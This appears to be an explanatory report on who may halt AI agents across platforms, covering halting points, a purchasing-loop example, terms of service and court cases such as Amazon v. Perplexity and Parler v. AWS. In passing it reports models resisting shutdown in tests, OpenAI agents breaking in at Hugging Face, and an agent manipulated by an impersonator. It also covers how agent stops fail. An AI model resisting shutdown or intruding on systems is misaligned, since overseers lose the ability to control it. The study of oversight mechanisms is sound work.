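# Who may pause AI agents across platforms, and who pays for a wrongful or late halt

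## What does it take to pause AI agents that run across many platforms?

An AI agent is a computer system that carries out tasks through tools, accounts or payments with little human involvement. For example, a chatbot can recommend a supplier of printer paper, while an agent can also order the paper on the supplier's website and pay for it. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) describes a shift from models that produce content to systems that plan and carry out complex tasks and increasingly serve as personal assistants and virtual co-workers.

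An AI agent consists of a large language model, such as GPT or Claude, and a separate, conventional program. The model takes in information about the situation and produces text, including requests such as "place this order". The model cannot act on these requests itself, so the program carries them out, using the passwords and digital keys that open the relevant accounts.

An agent's model and its program often belong to different companies. The model provider runs the model. A cloud host supplies the servers for the program, and sometimes for the model too. The agent acts on platforms such as marketplaces and social networks, and banks and card networks move the money it spends. The operator is the person or business that puts the agent to work and whose interests it serves. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented thirty prominent agents as of the end of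 2025, and nearly all relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Control over the rest of the chain varied a good deal. OpenAI supplies both the model and the program for its ChatGPT Agent. HubSpot, which makes business software, lets its customers build agents that run on OpenAI's models, and neither HubSpot nor the customer can fully see what the other has contributed.

A halt is any imposed stop to agent activity, temporary or permanent. The popular term is "kill switch", but powerful AI systems run across many computers and have no single off switch (Scribner, 2026, *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*).

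### Six halting points

In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) identifies six places where someone can halt a running agent: the model, the interfaces to tools and services, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the computer chips, and the electricity supply. Halting the agent at only one of these places leaves something running.

The model provider normally controls both the model and the servers it runs on. It can stop the model from generating new output, or stop the servers from answering requests. Either way, the agent receives no new instructions, but its program keeps running and may carry out the instructions it already has. It may also switch to another model. Nine of the thirty agents that Staufer and colleagues examined let the customer choose among model providers.

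The program reaches shops, databases and banks through tool interfaces. Perez lists the deployer, roughly the operator, as the usual controller of these connections. Cutting one connection may not stop the program, which may retry, pick a different tool or route the task another way. Marketplaces and card networks are at the other end of these connections, so they can also refuse the program's requests.

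The operator or the cloud host can shut down the program's server. This stops the program on that machine, but someone can restart it elsewhere, and the model stays available to its other users.

Withholding chips or cutting electricity is a less precise way to pause agents. A chip maker or a regulator can withhold processors, but today's export controls govern who acquires chips and don't restrict what owners then run on them. Scribner describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for chips that would work only with a valid authorisation. The think tank concedes that existing versions would need stronger protection against people determined to bypass them. A utility or a data centre can cut the power, but this stops the equipment in only one place and may corrupt the logs that investigators need to find out what happened.

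Stopping agents at any of the six halting points does not undo messages already sent, orders placed, payments made or records changed. Perez calls this the blind spot of stopping. He does not claim that his list is complete, and the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, exposed another halting point in the channel the agents used to communicate.

The products on sale control only some of the systems an agent uses. CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, released an "AI Kill Switch" in November 2026 that cuts an agent's access to its models. Controls over cloud servers, identities, apps and browsers were still in development, according to EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026), and CrowdStrike (2026) describes the switch as a foundation for later coordinated containment. MuleSoft,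 a Salesforce company, sells a switch that blocks the agent's credentials. According to Scribner, it can halt a single request, a session, an agent or an entire company account. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop twenty of the thirty agents they studied, but none for four that act autonomously. On some business platforms, the customer can only stop every agent at once or withdraw the deployment.

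Stopping an agent takes care even inside one program. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a technical study of the software that surrounds a model, requires that once the program accepts a stop, no tool starts, no new request goes to the model, open requests for human approval lapse, and helper agents stop. Common software falls short of this. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six open-source frameworks for building agents and found that in every one an action could still take effect after a stop. In five of them, one action could go ahead while another action from the same step waited for a person's approval, so a payment might go out before that person had responded. Khan observed such failures in 215 of 1,200 runs with live models. Khan designed the tests to provoke the fault, which was not triggered on more natural tasks, where the models made their changes one at a time.

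Some models have also resisted shutdown in controlled tests, which is a reason to place the halt somewhere the agent cannot alter it.

### Ten thousand purchasing agents

In an invented example, four hundred businesses run ten thousand purchasing agents that all use one hosted model. Their programs run on two cloud hosts, and they shop on three marketplaces and pay through one card network. A fault stops the agents from registering that their orders have gone through, so they keep reordering in a loop. The unwanted orders cost $1 million a minute. A full halt would end the loop, but it would also stop purchases the businesses need and hold up other people's work, costing lawful users $2 million an hour.

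Each company sees a piece of this and can stop a piece of it.

| Company | What it can see | What it can stop | What carries on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the 400 operators | Its own orders and bills | Its own agents, about 25 | The agents of the other 399 |
| Model provider | Similar requests from 400 customers, but not which orders went through or which were wanted | New instructions, for one customer or for all | Orders already issued; programs able to switch models |
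| Each cloud host | Programs running on its servers, and their traffic | Those programs | Programs on the other host, or restarted there |
| Card network | Cardholders, sellers and amounts | New card payments | Orders on invoice; goods already paid for |
| Each marketplace | Orders and buyers' accounts on its own site | Orders on its own site | Orders on the other two |

The loop may be hard to recognise from any of these positions. PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents* (2026) notes that an agent that pays a vendor twice does so under a real employee or system login. The second payment can therefore look like any other to the card network. The marketplaces may not know that their customers are agents, and could reasonably mistake the loop for strong sales. Only seven of the thirty agents in the index by Staufer and colleagues publish stable identifiers and network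 addresses that a website can check, and six present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser.

On these figures, it makes sense to stop early, because the loop costs $60 million an hour, thirty times as much as the full halt. If a halt worked at once and everywhere, it would reduce expected losses whenever the chance of a real loop exceeded one in thirty. If the loop were real, taking ten minutes to confirm it would cost $10 million, as much as a five-hour halt. But a thirty-hour halt would cost as much as an hour of the loop, and nobody would have these figures in the first few minutes.

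Acting alone is also of limited use. If the orders fall evenly on the three marketplaces, one that blocks the agents prevents at most a third of the loss, and none if the agents move their orders to the other two. The model provider can reach all ten thousand agents, but it cannot tell a repeated order from a large one without help from someone who knows what the businesses wanted.

### Throttling, suspension, termination and recall

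A company that halts an agent must also decide how severe the halt should be. Throttling slows activity. For example, a marketplace might cut the orders it accepts from each agent from one a minute to one every ten minutes. Suspension stops activity temporarily and leaves the account, data and program in place for a restart. Termination stops it permanently, for example by closing the account. Recall applies to a system that customers already have. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, it covers any measure that aims to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use. In the United States, the AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order throttling, suspension or shutdown. A member of the House of Representatives introduced the bill in July 2026, and Congress has not enacted it.

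Throttling is a poor choice in the purchasing case, though it may be the cautious one when the evidence is thin. Slowing the agents to a tenth of their speed would still leave $6 million an hour in unwanted orders, three times the cost of stopping them altogether. A narrower throttle that refused only repeat orders would work much better, provided that the marketplace could tell them from intentional restocking.

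Stopping an agent abruptly can itself cause harm. Perez compares agents with three older systems. Anyone can press the red button on an escalator, and pressing it is generally safe. Trained staff must shut down a chemical plant in a set order, because a sudden stop can cause an explosion. On a railway, stopping one train affects every train behind it, so drivers and controllers have to coordinate. Agents combine the last two problems. If the model provider suspends service between two steps of a purchase, a business may have paid for goods without confirming the delivery, or changed its stock records without placing the order.

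### Ability, authority, legitimacy and liability

Perez analyses a stop along four dimensions: what the technology makes possible, who may order the stop, what evidence justifies it, and whose knowledge counts in the decision. A slightly different division is more useful for the dispute that would follow the purchasing case.

Pausing an agent across platforms requires technical ability, such as a cloud host's ability to switch off its servers or a card network's ability to decline payments. It also requires authority, the legal right or power to halt the agent, which might come from a contract, a statute or an official order. Often, one party has the ability and another has the authority. Perez observes that being able to put up a technical barrier does not give a firm the legal right to do so. A public authority may have the power to order a halt but no means of carrying it out. According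 to Perez, the developer, the deployer and the infrastructure company can each stop part of an agentic AI system, but no single actor has the capacity or the authority to stop all of it.

Anyone who orders a pause also needs to prove they have the authority to do so. Perez recounts a documented deployment in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. Making agents easy to stop makes wrongful stops more likely, and a rival who could impersonate the model provider could shut down all four hundred businesses.

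Legitimacy concerns whether the people affected have good reason to accept a halt, given its legal basis, criteria, fairness and the chance of review. A halt can be feasible while its legitimacy is disputed. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department directed Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to bar foreign nationals from two of them. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everybody, and full access returned only on 1 July. Anthropic complied but disputed that the evidence warranted the halt. It accepted that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a statutory process "that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

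Liability determines who pays for a wrongful or late halt. A wrongful halt is one made without authority, without sufficient grounds, or more broadly than the danger required. A late halt is one that comes after it should have, or never comes. In the purchasing case, the model provider could face both complaints if it waited twenty minutes, let $20 million of unwanted orders through, and then cut off customers whose agents were working properly. Even if it had the authority to cut them off, that would not settle what it owes for the delay.

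### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez also looked at what happens in practice, using the May 2026 contents of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms. He set aside 80 of its 1,480 incidents to develop his method. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then independently classified the other 1,400 by whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, if anything, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez settled some of their disagreements by his own judgement and the rest by rules fixed in advance. He excluded 187 incidents in which the AI was incidental, which left 1,213.

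In 972 of these cases, about 80%, nothing stopped the system. A withdrawal after the harm was complete did not count as a stop. Of the 241 stops, 76 came from companies' own decisions to withdraw a system, 58 from administrative or executive orders, 41 from courts, 34 from platforms and cloud providers, and 32 from automatic cut-offs inside the system, the nearest thing to a kill switch.

The database collects things that went wrong, and a halt that averts a harm is unlikely to make the news, so the 80% is not the chance that a harmful AI system will go unstopped. The coding is also uncertain. The two models' codes for what stopped the system matched in 80% of the retained incidents, but their codes for feasibility matched in only 60%. When Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases where the codes matched, he changed five.

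In 340 of the 972 unstopped incidents, a stop was available and nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible but absent, which Perez attributes to a lack of legal or institutional authority in 506 cases and a lack of technical ability in 126. Much of the difference between those two counts comes from one coding rule. He instructed the models to treat deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as legal gaps, and Claude cited that rule in its stated reasons for 331 of the 506. A reader who thinks the obstacle to stopping deepfakes is technical would count far fewer legal gaps.

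The missing element varied with the type of harm and the type of system. Authority was missing in 92% of the economic cases, 90% of the societal and 83% of the informational, but in only 20% of the physical ones. Among agentic systems, five cases (14%) lacked authority and thirty lacked technical ability. Perez did not register this breakdown in advance and presents it as exploratory. The purchasing agents are agentic and the harm they do is economic, so they would belong both to a group that mostly lacked technical ability and to one that mostly lacked authority. Of the thirty agentic cases without the technical means to stop, 23 involved vehicles or robots and six involved software agents. Six cases are too few to show whether a lack of ability or a lack of authority would first prevent a halt to a program that shops through accounts that several companies can close.

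## When may a platform suspend or block an agent?

In the United States, a platform may generally suspend or block an agent whenever its contract with the user allows it, and most contracts allow it on broad grounds. Getting a court to keep out an agent that gets around the block is harder. In August 2026, a federal appeals court held that Amazon probably could not use the anti-hacking laws against a shopping agent made by Perplexity, an AI company. Amazon has since turned to its contract with its customers.

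### What the terms of service allow

Anyone who opens an account accepts the company's terms of service, which make access conditional. The company can suspend the account without breaching the contract if the user breaks a condition or if the terms let it withdraw access at will. The terms matter most for paying customers. A business in the United States is mostly free to turn away someone to whom it has promised nothing, subject to discrimination and competition law, but a company that has sold a year's access needs grounds in the contract to end it early.

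The table compares the standard terms of two model providers and two marketplaces. Companies revise these terms often, and large customers may negotiate their own.

| Terms | Grounds | Notice | Who judges | What the company can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, for businesses (June 2025) | Risk to its services; breach of its usage rules; legal bars; loss of a supplier it needs | Reasonable efforts to give written notice | Anthropic, on a reasonable belief | All or part of the customer's access to Anthropic's services |
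| OpenAI, for individuals (December 2024) | Breach of its terms; legal duty; risk or harm to OpenAI, its users or anyone else | No promise of advance notice on these grounds, but the user can appeal | OpenAI | The user's access to OpenAI's services |
| Amazon, for US shoppers (2025) | None needed | No promise | Amazon, in its sole discretion | Accounts, service and orders on Amazon |
| eBay, for US users (February 2026) | Abuse of its services, or any other reason | No promise | eBay, in its sole discretion | Accounts and access on eBay |

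Marketplaces keep more discretion than model providers. Since February 2026, eBay's US terms have also barred "buy-for-me" agents, and any automated process that places orders without human review, unless eBay has given permission. An unapproved purchasing agent therefore breaks eBay's terms even if it works as intended.

Anthropic's grounds fit the purchasing case less well. Agents stuck in a reordering loop may not threaten Anthropic's services, and a business with faulty software hasn't clearly misused the model. OpenAI's reference to harm to "anyone else" would more clearly cover the loop. A model provider that wants to stop malfunctioning agents as well as misused ones should list malfunction as a ground in its terms.

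Other laws limit these clauses. American courts read a duty of good faith into contracts, although they are reluctant to use it to override an express right to act at will. In the European Union, platforms must give reasons for many suspensions.

### Why a contract reaches only one service

A contract binds only the parties who made it. Amazon's terms let it close a customer's Amazon account, but give it no power over the same customer's eBay account or the server that runs the customer's agent. When a model provider suspends a customer, the customer's agents may stop working on every site they were using, but in law the provider has only withdrawn its own service. If the agents switch to another company's model, the first provider can't use its suspension clause to stop them.

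A provider could also require each business customer to agree to stop its agents everywhere on request, whichever model they were using. A customer who ignored a request would be in breach, and the provider could end the contract or sue for its losses. But the provider still could not log in to the customer's server and stop the agents itself unless the customer had also granted that access.

Marketplaces have a further difficulty because their contract is with the shopper, and the company that designed the shopper's agent may not have agreed to any terms. To act against that company, a marketplace needs a law that applies to people who haven't signed its terms, and Amazon thought it had found such a law.

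### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity's Comet is a web browser that runs on the user's computer and includes an optional agent, the Assistant, which can shop on the user's instructions. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the Assistant sends screenshots of the browser to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The browser then follows these instructions on Amazon's site. On the evidence before the appeals court, Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's.

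Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not authorise Perplexity's AI products in its store. Perplexity declined to label the Assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon recognise and block it, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). On 19 August 2025, Amazon put up a technical barrier to keep Comet out of customers' accounts. Amazon's complaint, described in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, alleges that Perplexity got around the barrier within 24 hours by releasing an update. Amazon complained to Perplexity's chief executive twice in September. On 31 October, a lawyer for Amazon accused Perplexity of persistently refusing to operate transparently and told it to stop using its agents in the store (Kaba, *Demand to Cease and Desist*, 2025).

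Amazon sued in a federal court in California in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian statute. The federal Act lets a company sue someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, or exceeds their authorisation, and obtains information from it. The company must also have lost at least $5,000 within a year.

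On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction that barred Perplexity from using Comet to buy from Amazon on shoppers' behalf until the court decided the case, Bloomberg Law reported in *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026). She thought the question close but found that Amazon was likely to win because it had not authorised Perplexity's access, whether or not its customers had, as Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* recounts. Perplexity sought a bond to cover its losses if the order proved wrong. By 17 March, two judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, had paused the order during the appeal, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

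A three-judge panel vacated the injunction on 4 August, basing its reasoning on the meaning of "access". The Supreme Court had held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that to access a computer means to enter it or a particular part of it. The panel found that Perplexity had not entered Amazon's computers itself, since only the user's browser communicated with them. It also found that Perplexity had not entered them by using the Assistant as its instrument, because the user entered, with the Assistant's help, and receiving screenshots and sending back instructions did not amount to entry. The Assistant could not be the intruder either, because the Act applies to "whoever" gains access, which means a person or a company, and the panel held that the Assistant is a tool "however advanced" it may be.

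The panel also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The Act uses the same words to define both a crime and a civil claim, so a broad reading might have made criminals of shoppers who used an AI browser. The Californian claim failed along with the federal one. California defines access more broadly, but liability under its statute still depends on who gains access or causes it.

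An injunction also depends on the harm each side would suffer, and here too the panel favoured Perplexity. Amazon had argued that the Assistant might not choose the best product or price for the customer, but the panel thought this was weak and abstract evidence of harm. Amazon's cybersecurity concerns did not persuade the judges either.

The decision is narrower than some headlines suggest. The panel predicted who would probably win, based on an early record. It said that it was not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and it left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs such as trespass. In comments that follow McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and runs the blog that published the article, quotes a footnote that preserves Amazon's ability to regulate access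 through "private terms of service for its users". The footnote refers only to terms for Amazon's users, and the panel did not decide that those terms bind Perplexity.

McCarthy welcomed the ruling, and the digital rights group EFF, which had filed a brief in the case, called it legally and technically correct. But the ruling depends heavily on where the software runs. If Perplexity moved the browser from the shopper's laptop to its own servers, Amazon might receive the same clicks and orders, but Perplexity's computers would be contacting Amazon's, and the panel's main reason would no longer apply. Cooley and Ropes & Gray warn developers that such a design carries more risk. Goldman expects courts to look closely at how much an agent's maker does for its users. He thinks the maker becomes legally responsible beyond some point that nobody has yet defined, so he predicts inconsistent rulings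 and high legal costs.

Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that website owners are best placed to guard against rogue agents and should set the terms on which agents enter, according to MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026). The court refused on 10 September and left the August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

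Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law instead of hacking law, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). In the complaint, Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If Amazon could prove that Perplexity's servers did contact Amazon's, that would undercut the factual basis of the August decision.

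### Amazon's block on Muse

Amazon blocked Meta's Muse, an AI assistant that can complete purchases with the user's permission, after Meta declined to remove Amazon's store from it. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) lists Amazon's stated reasons as security, privacy and transparency. Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to capture customers' login details. Meta said at the launch that Muse stores these details securely and cannot see users' passwords or payment methods.

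When shoppers send Muse to Amazon, the company now tells them in a pop-up that using an unauthorised agent breaches the Conditions of Use they accepted. Amazon addresses the shopper because its contract is with the shopper. An Amazon spokesperson compared Muse to a food delivery app, which should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is imperfect, since the shopper already has an Amazon account and could place the same order by hand.

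Muse also differs from Comet in where it runs. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Muse runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, so Meta's computers would be the ones contacting Amazon's. The Ninth Circuit left that situation open, so Amazon may have a better claim against Meta under the hacking laws than it had against Perplexity.

### Blocking an agent and having a right to exclude it

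Amazon did not need to win such a claim to block Muse. The August ruling prevented Amazon, for the time being, from using a court order to keep Comet out, but it did not require Amazon to let Comet in. A website can still refuse requests from agents like Comet if it can recognise them. Rijo's *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (2026) carries the subheading that retailers now face agents "no statute lets them bar", which is true only of getting a court to bar such agents under the hacking statutes.

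A still weaker measure is a request in robots.txt, a file that lists which parts of a site automated visitors should avoid. Amazon has edited its file to ask several of OpenAI's crawlers to stay away, but EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* points out that the request is not legally binding and the crawlers can ignore it.

A legal right to exclude becomes important when an agent gets past the block, as Comet did in August 2025. Before hacking statutes became the usual tool, website owners sued for trespass to chattels, a tort that covers interference with another person's movable property. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a company that compared online auctions was sending eBay about 100,000 automated requests a day. eBay blocked 169 network addresses it believed the company was using, but the company got around the blocks through other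 machines. Although the requests made up at most about 1.5% of eBay's traffic, a federal court in California granted an injunction, partly because other companies might do the same and together overload eBay's servers.

The California Supreme Court narrowed the tort three years later in *Intel v. Hamidi*. A former Intel employee had sent six rounds of critical emails to thousands of the company's staff and evaded Intel's attempts to block them. Intel argued that the emails distracted its employees. The court ruled against Intel, four to three, because the tort protects the computers, and the emails had neither damaged them nor impaired how they worked. The court said the eBay decision rested on a threat to eBay's servers.

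*Hamidi* is a serious obstacle for a marketplace that wants to exclude shopping agents in California. An agent that browses at roughly human speed puts little load on a server. The harms that Amazon complains of, such as a worse shopping experience or a risk to customers' passwords, mostly do not involve slower servers. A marketplace could try eBay's successful argument that millions of agents would add up to a real burden, but it would need evidence.

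In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, a court issued a preliminary injunction ordering LinkedIn to stop blocking hiQ, a company that collected data from public LinkedIn profiles and sold analyses of it to employers. LinkedIn had told hiQ to stop collecting the data in 2017 and moved to block it. The court granted the injunction because losing the data threatened to put hiQ out of business and LinkedIn might have been interfering wrongfully with hiQ's contracts. The Ninth Circuit upheld the order in 2019 and again in 2022, holding that the hacking statute probably did not cover pages open to everyone.

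LinkedIn eventually won on its contract claim. hiQ had accepted LinkedIn's user agreement, and in November 2022 the trial court found that hiQ had broken it by scraping data and using fake profiles. Ropes & Gray report that hiQ then consented to a judgment for $500,000 and a permanent injunction. Amazon's new approach resembles LinkedIn's, but Amazon needs a contract that binds Perplexity. It could try to show that Perplexity itself accepted the Conditions of Use, perhaps by opening accounts to test Comet. Otherwise, it could argue that Perplexity wrongfully induced Amazon's customers to break their own agreements with Amazon.

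Amazon could also pursue its customers directly. The August ruling protects Perplexity by treating the user as the one who "accesses" Amazon, and Goldman asks what that means for users. He sees a danger in letting websites set contractual barriers that ordinary people may breach unknowingly. But he accepts that website owners need some right to exclude so they can fend off attacks, and he expects them to claim more than they need. Suing shoppers would be unattractive for a retailer, so in practice the contract mainly serves to justify a suspension.

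Congress could change these rules. In 2026, Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, which would create a federal framework for consumer-facing agents, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*. The bill's full title refers to "gatekeeper exchange" and "nondiscriminatory transfer", which suggests some concern about platforms that block agents. The bill is a proposal, so it does not currently give agents a right to access platforms.

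### What Section 230(c)(2) protects

The user or the agent's maker may sue a platform that blocks an agent. Section 230(c)(2) of the Communications Decency Act, a United States statute of 1996, gives online services a defence to some of these claims. A service that acts voluntarily and in good faith is not liable in civil law for restricting access to "material" that it considers obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable". A second part protects those who supply the technical means for such restrictions, such as the makers of filters. Because Section 230(c)(2) offers only a defence, it would not have helped Amazon to keep Comet out.

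The defence covers a halt to an agent's purchases only if those purchases count as "material". Messages, reviews and product listings that agents produce plainly count, and agent software probably does too. In *Zango v. Kaspersky* (2009), the Ninth Circuit protected a security company whose product had blocked another firm's advertising software. A platform that removed a dangerous plug-in for agents from its app store could rely on that decision.

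An order for printer paper is harder to fit within the provision, because a marketplace that refuses the order is declining a sale rather than hiding content. If the data in an order counted as "material", as a lawyer could argue, the defence would cover almost any refusal to do business online, including a bank's refusal to transfer money. The other words in the provision describe offensive content, and Congress wrote it to encourage services to screen such content. The better view is that the provision does not cover stopping a transaction, and that a platform should look to its contract for protection.

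The platform's motive also matters. In *Enigma Software v. Malwarebytes* (2019), a security company had labelled a competitor's programs a threat, and the Ninth Circuit held that the defence does not cover blocking done to hurt a competitor. This could be a problem for Amazon, which offers its own shopping bots and, according to TechSpot, earned $68 billion from advertising last year, some of which depends on people looking at its pages. Meta or Perplexity could say that Amazon's security concerns are a cover for protecting that income. Amazon could reply that an agent that hides its identity is a security problem whoever makes it.

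### One marketplace in the purchasing case

Suppose one of the three marketplaces in the purchasing case is in California, uses terms like eBay's, and receives a third of the unwanted orders. If each agent places one order a minute, the marketplace receives about 3,300 orders a minute, worth about $330,000. It notices that the same accounts keep buying the same goods.

The platform may suspend those accounts at once. If it never approved the agents, they were already in breach of its terms, and its discretion to suspend accounts would be enough in any case. It does not have to prove a loop. If it approved them, for instance by giving the businesses a special interface for automated orders, the terms of that interface may promise notice or limit the grounds for suspension, and the platform should check them first. Suspending an account also stops employees from buying through it by hand, which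 is another reason to refuse only the repeat orders. For orders already placed, a right to cancel like the one in Amazon's terms would be more useful than a right to suspend.

The marketplace's legal position weakens if the agents come back through new accounts. It could sue the four hundred businesses for breach of contract. It might also use the hacking statute against a business that returned after a written order to stay out. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held a company liable for continuing to reach Facebook's site through users' accounts after Facebook told it to stop. The model provider would be much harder to sue under that statute because, like Perplexity, it only receives information and sends back instructions. A trespass claim would probably fail too, because the harm is to the businesses' bank balances, not to the marketplace's servers, which can handle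 a few thousand extra orders a minute.

The terms allow the marketplace to stop the agents on its own site but do not require it to, even while it earns a commission on every unwanted order.

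## When may a cloud host or network operator cut agents off?

A cloud host can usually suspend a customer at once under its contract. The permitted grounds cover most serious misuse but may not cover an agent that is merely faulty. An outsider that wants to remove agents from someone else's servers generally needs a court order. American courts have granted such orders without first hearing from the people affected, and one order in 2014 cut off well over a million innocent customers.

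### What a host controls and what it can see

Unlike a marketplace, a cloud host can stop an agent's activity on every site, whichever model the agent uses, by shutting down the server that runs its program. The shutdown may also take down the customer's website, stock records and payroll, because businesses often run many systems from one cloud account.

The host usually knows less than the marketplace about what it is stopping. It can see how hard a server is working, how much traffic it sends and where that traffic goes. Orders are normally encrypted in transit, so the host cannot tell a first order for printer paper from a ninth. It could look inside the server, but its contract may restrict that. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, promises not to access customers' content except to maintain or provide its services or to comply with the law. Google Cloud reserves the right to review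 customers' applications and data when investigating a possible breach of its rules.

Network operators carry the traffic or run the directories that turn website names into numerical addresses. They see even less of what an agent is doing than cloud hosts do, and their tools are less precise. Disabling a domain name, for example, can make every service under that name unreachable. In the European Union, a 2015 regulation lets internet access providers block particular traffic only to comply with the law, protect the network's security or manage exceptional congestion. An agent sending a few thousand mistaken orders a minute would be unlikely to qualify. In the United States, a federal appeals court struck down the national net neutrality rules in January 2025, which leaves the matter mostly to contracts and state law.

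### Suspension clauses at AWS and Microsoft

The table compares the standard terms that AWS updated in June 2026 with the online subscription agreement that Microsoft last updated in March 2019.

| | AWS | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers | Security risk to AWS or anyone else; possible harm to its systems or other customers; possible liability for AWS or a third party; possible fraud; material breach; non-payment; insolvency | Need to prevent unauthorised access to customer data; unanswered infringement claim; non-payment; breach of the acceptable-use policy or other terms |
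| Notice | Suspension takes effect "immediately upon notice" | Notice first, unless Microsoft reasonably believes it must act immediately; 30 days for non-payment |
| Extent | Any part of the service, or all of it | The minimum necessary part, only while the need lasts |
| The customer's own customers | The customer answers for them and must cut off violators; AWS owes them no support without a separate agreement | The customer controls their access and answers for their use |

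AWS can suspend customers on broader grounds than Microsoft, since it need only "reasonably determine" that a customer's use *could* expose a third party to liability. Microsoft agrees to suspend only the minimum necessary, and its *For Online Services* repeats that limit for breaches of its acceptable-use policy. A host bound by that limit should stop a faulty agent but leave the customer's other programs, such as payroll, running.

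Neither host promises to warn the people who depend on its customer. If a host suspends a company that runs shopping agents for a thousand households, the households must seek any remedy from the company. During a suspension, an AWS customer still owes any fees AWS bills and earns no service credits for the lost time.

Many of the grounds for suspension come from acceptable-use policies, and hosts have begun to add AI provisions to their terms. In October 2024, Google added a provision on "Generative AI Safety and Abuse" to the suspension section of its cloud terms, according to its change log (Google Cloud, 2026). Google can suspend a project without warning if a breach creates an emergency security issue. Its help page says it answers most appeals within two business days, which is a long wait for a business that is offline.

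### Parler v. Amazon Web Services

Parler was a social network with 15 million accounts that ran on AWS. On 9 January 2021, three days after the riot at the US Capitol, AWS told Parler it would suspend the company's account the following night because Parler was not removing posts that encouraged violence. Parler went offline on the night of 10 January and sued the next morning, alleging breach of contract, a conspiracy to favour Twitter, and interference with its business.

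On 21 January 2021, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington refused to make AWS restore Parler's service (*Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, 2021). Parler argued that it was entitled to 30 days to fix any breach. But the next clause of the contract let AWS terminate immediately whenever it had the right to suspend, and AWS could suspend for any breach. Parler did not deny that some posts broke the rules, and it admitted to a backlog of 26,000 posts that might have encouraged violence. The US Constitution's free-speech guarantee did not protect Parler, because it restricts governments and AWS is a private company.

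The court accepted that going out of business might be irreparable harm, but Parler had conceded that money could compensate for much of its loss. Such a concession weakens a customer's case for getting back online quickly. Parler returned with another host in mid-February, according to MyNorthwest's *Parler drops Amazon lawsuit, then files new one in King County court* (2021). In March it dropped the federal case and sued for damages in state court. Amazon moved the new case to federal court, and a judge later sent it back, according to The Chronicle's *Parler's Dispute With Amazon Headed Back to King County Superior Court*.

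Lawyers disagreed about how fair this was. In *Court Rejects Parler's Demand That Amazon Host Its Services*, on Eric Goldman's blog, one commentator found it odd that a 30-day clause could count for so little, and doubted that AWS treated all its customers alike. Goldman was less troubled, and thought Parler had made a bad business decision by relying on one supplier for an essential service.

AWS's current terms would give Parler a somewhat better case. A breach must now be material, and if the customer could fix the problem, AWS can terminate at once only if it remains unfixed 30 days after the suspension. But AWS could still suspend Parler immediately, which would take the social network offline just as termination would.

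### Nayara Energy and the Israeli military unit

Rosneft, the Russian state oil company, owns about 49% of Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner. The European Union sanctioned Nayara on 18 July 2025. Within days, Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara, and staff lost access to their email and to company data. Nayara went to the Delhi High Court, arguing that it had paid for its licences and that neither Indian nor American law required Microsoft to stop. Microsoft restored the services by 30 July, and the case ended without a ruling on whether the suspension was lawful.

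Nayara got its systems back much faster than Parler did, though it is unclear how much the lawsuit helped. The case shows that a host's legal exposure in one place can lead it to cut off a customer in another. EU sanctions bind companies established in the EU and business done there, so an American host with European subsidiaries has reason to be careful even when its customer is in India. The customer can do little to prepare except keep a copy of its data elsewhere.

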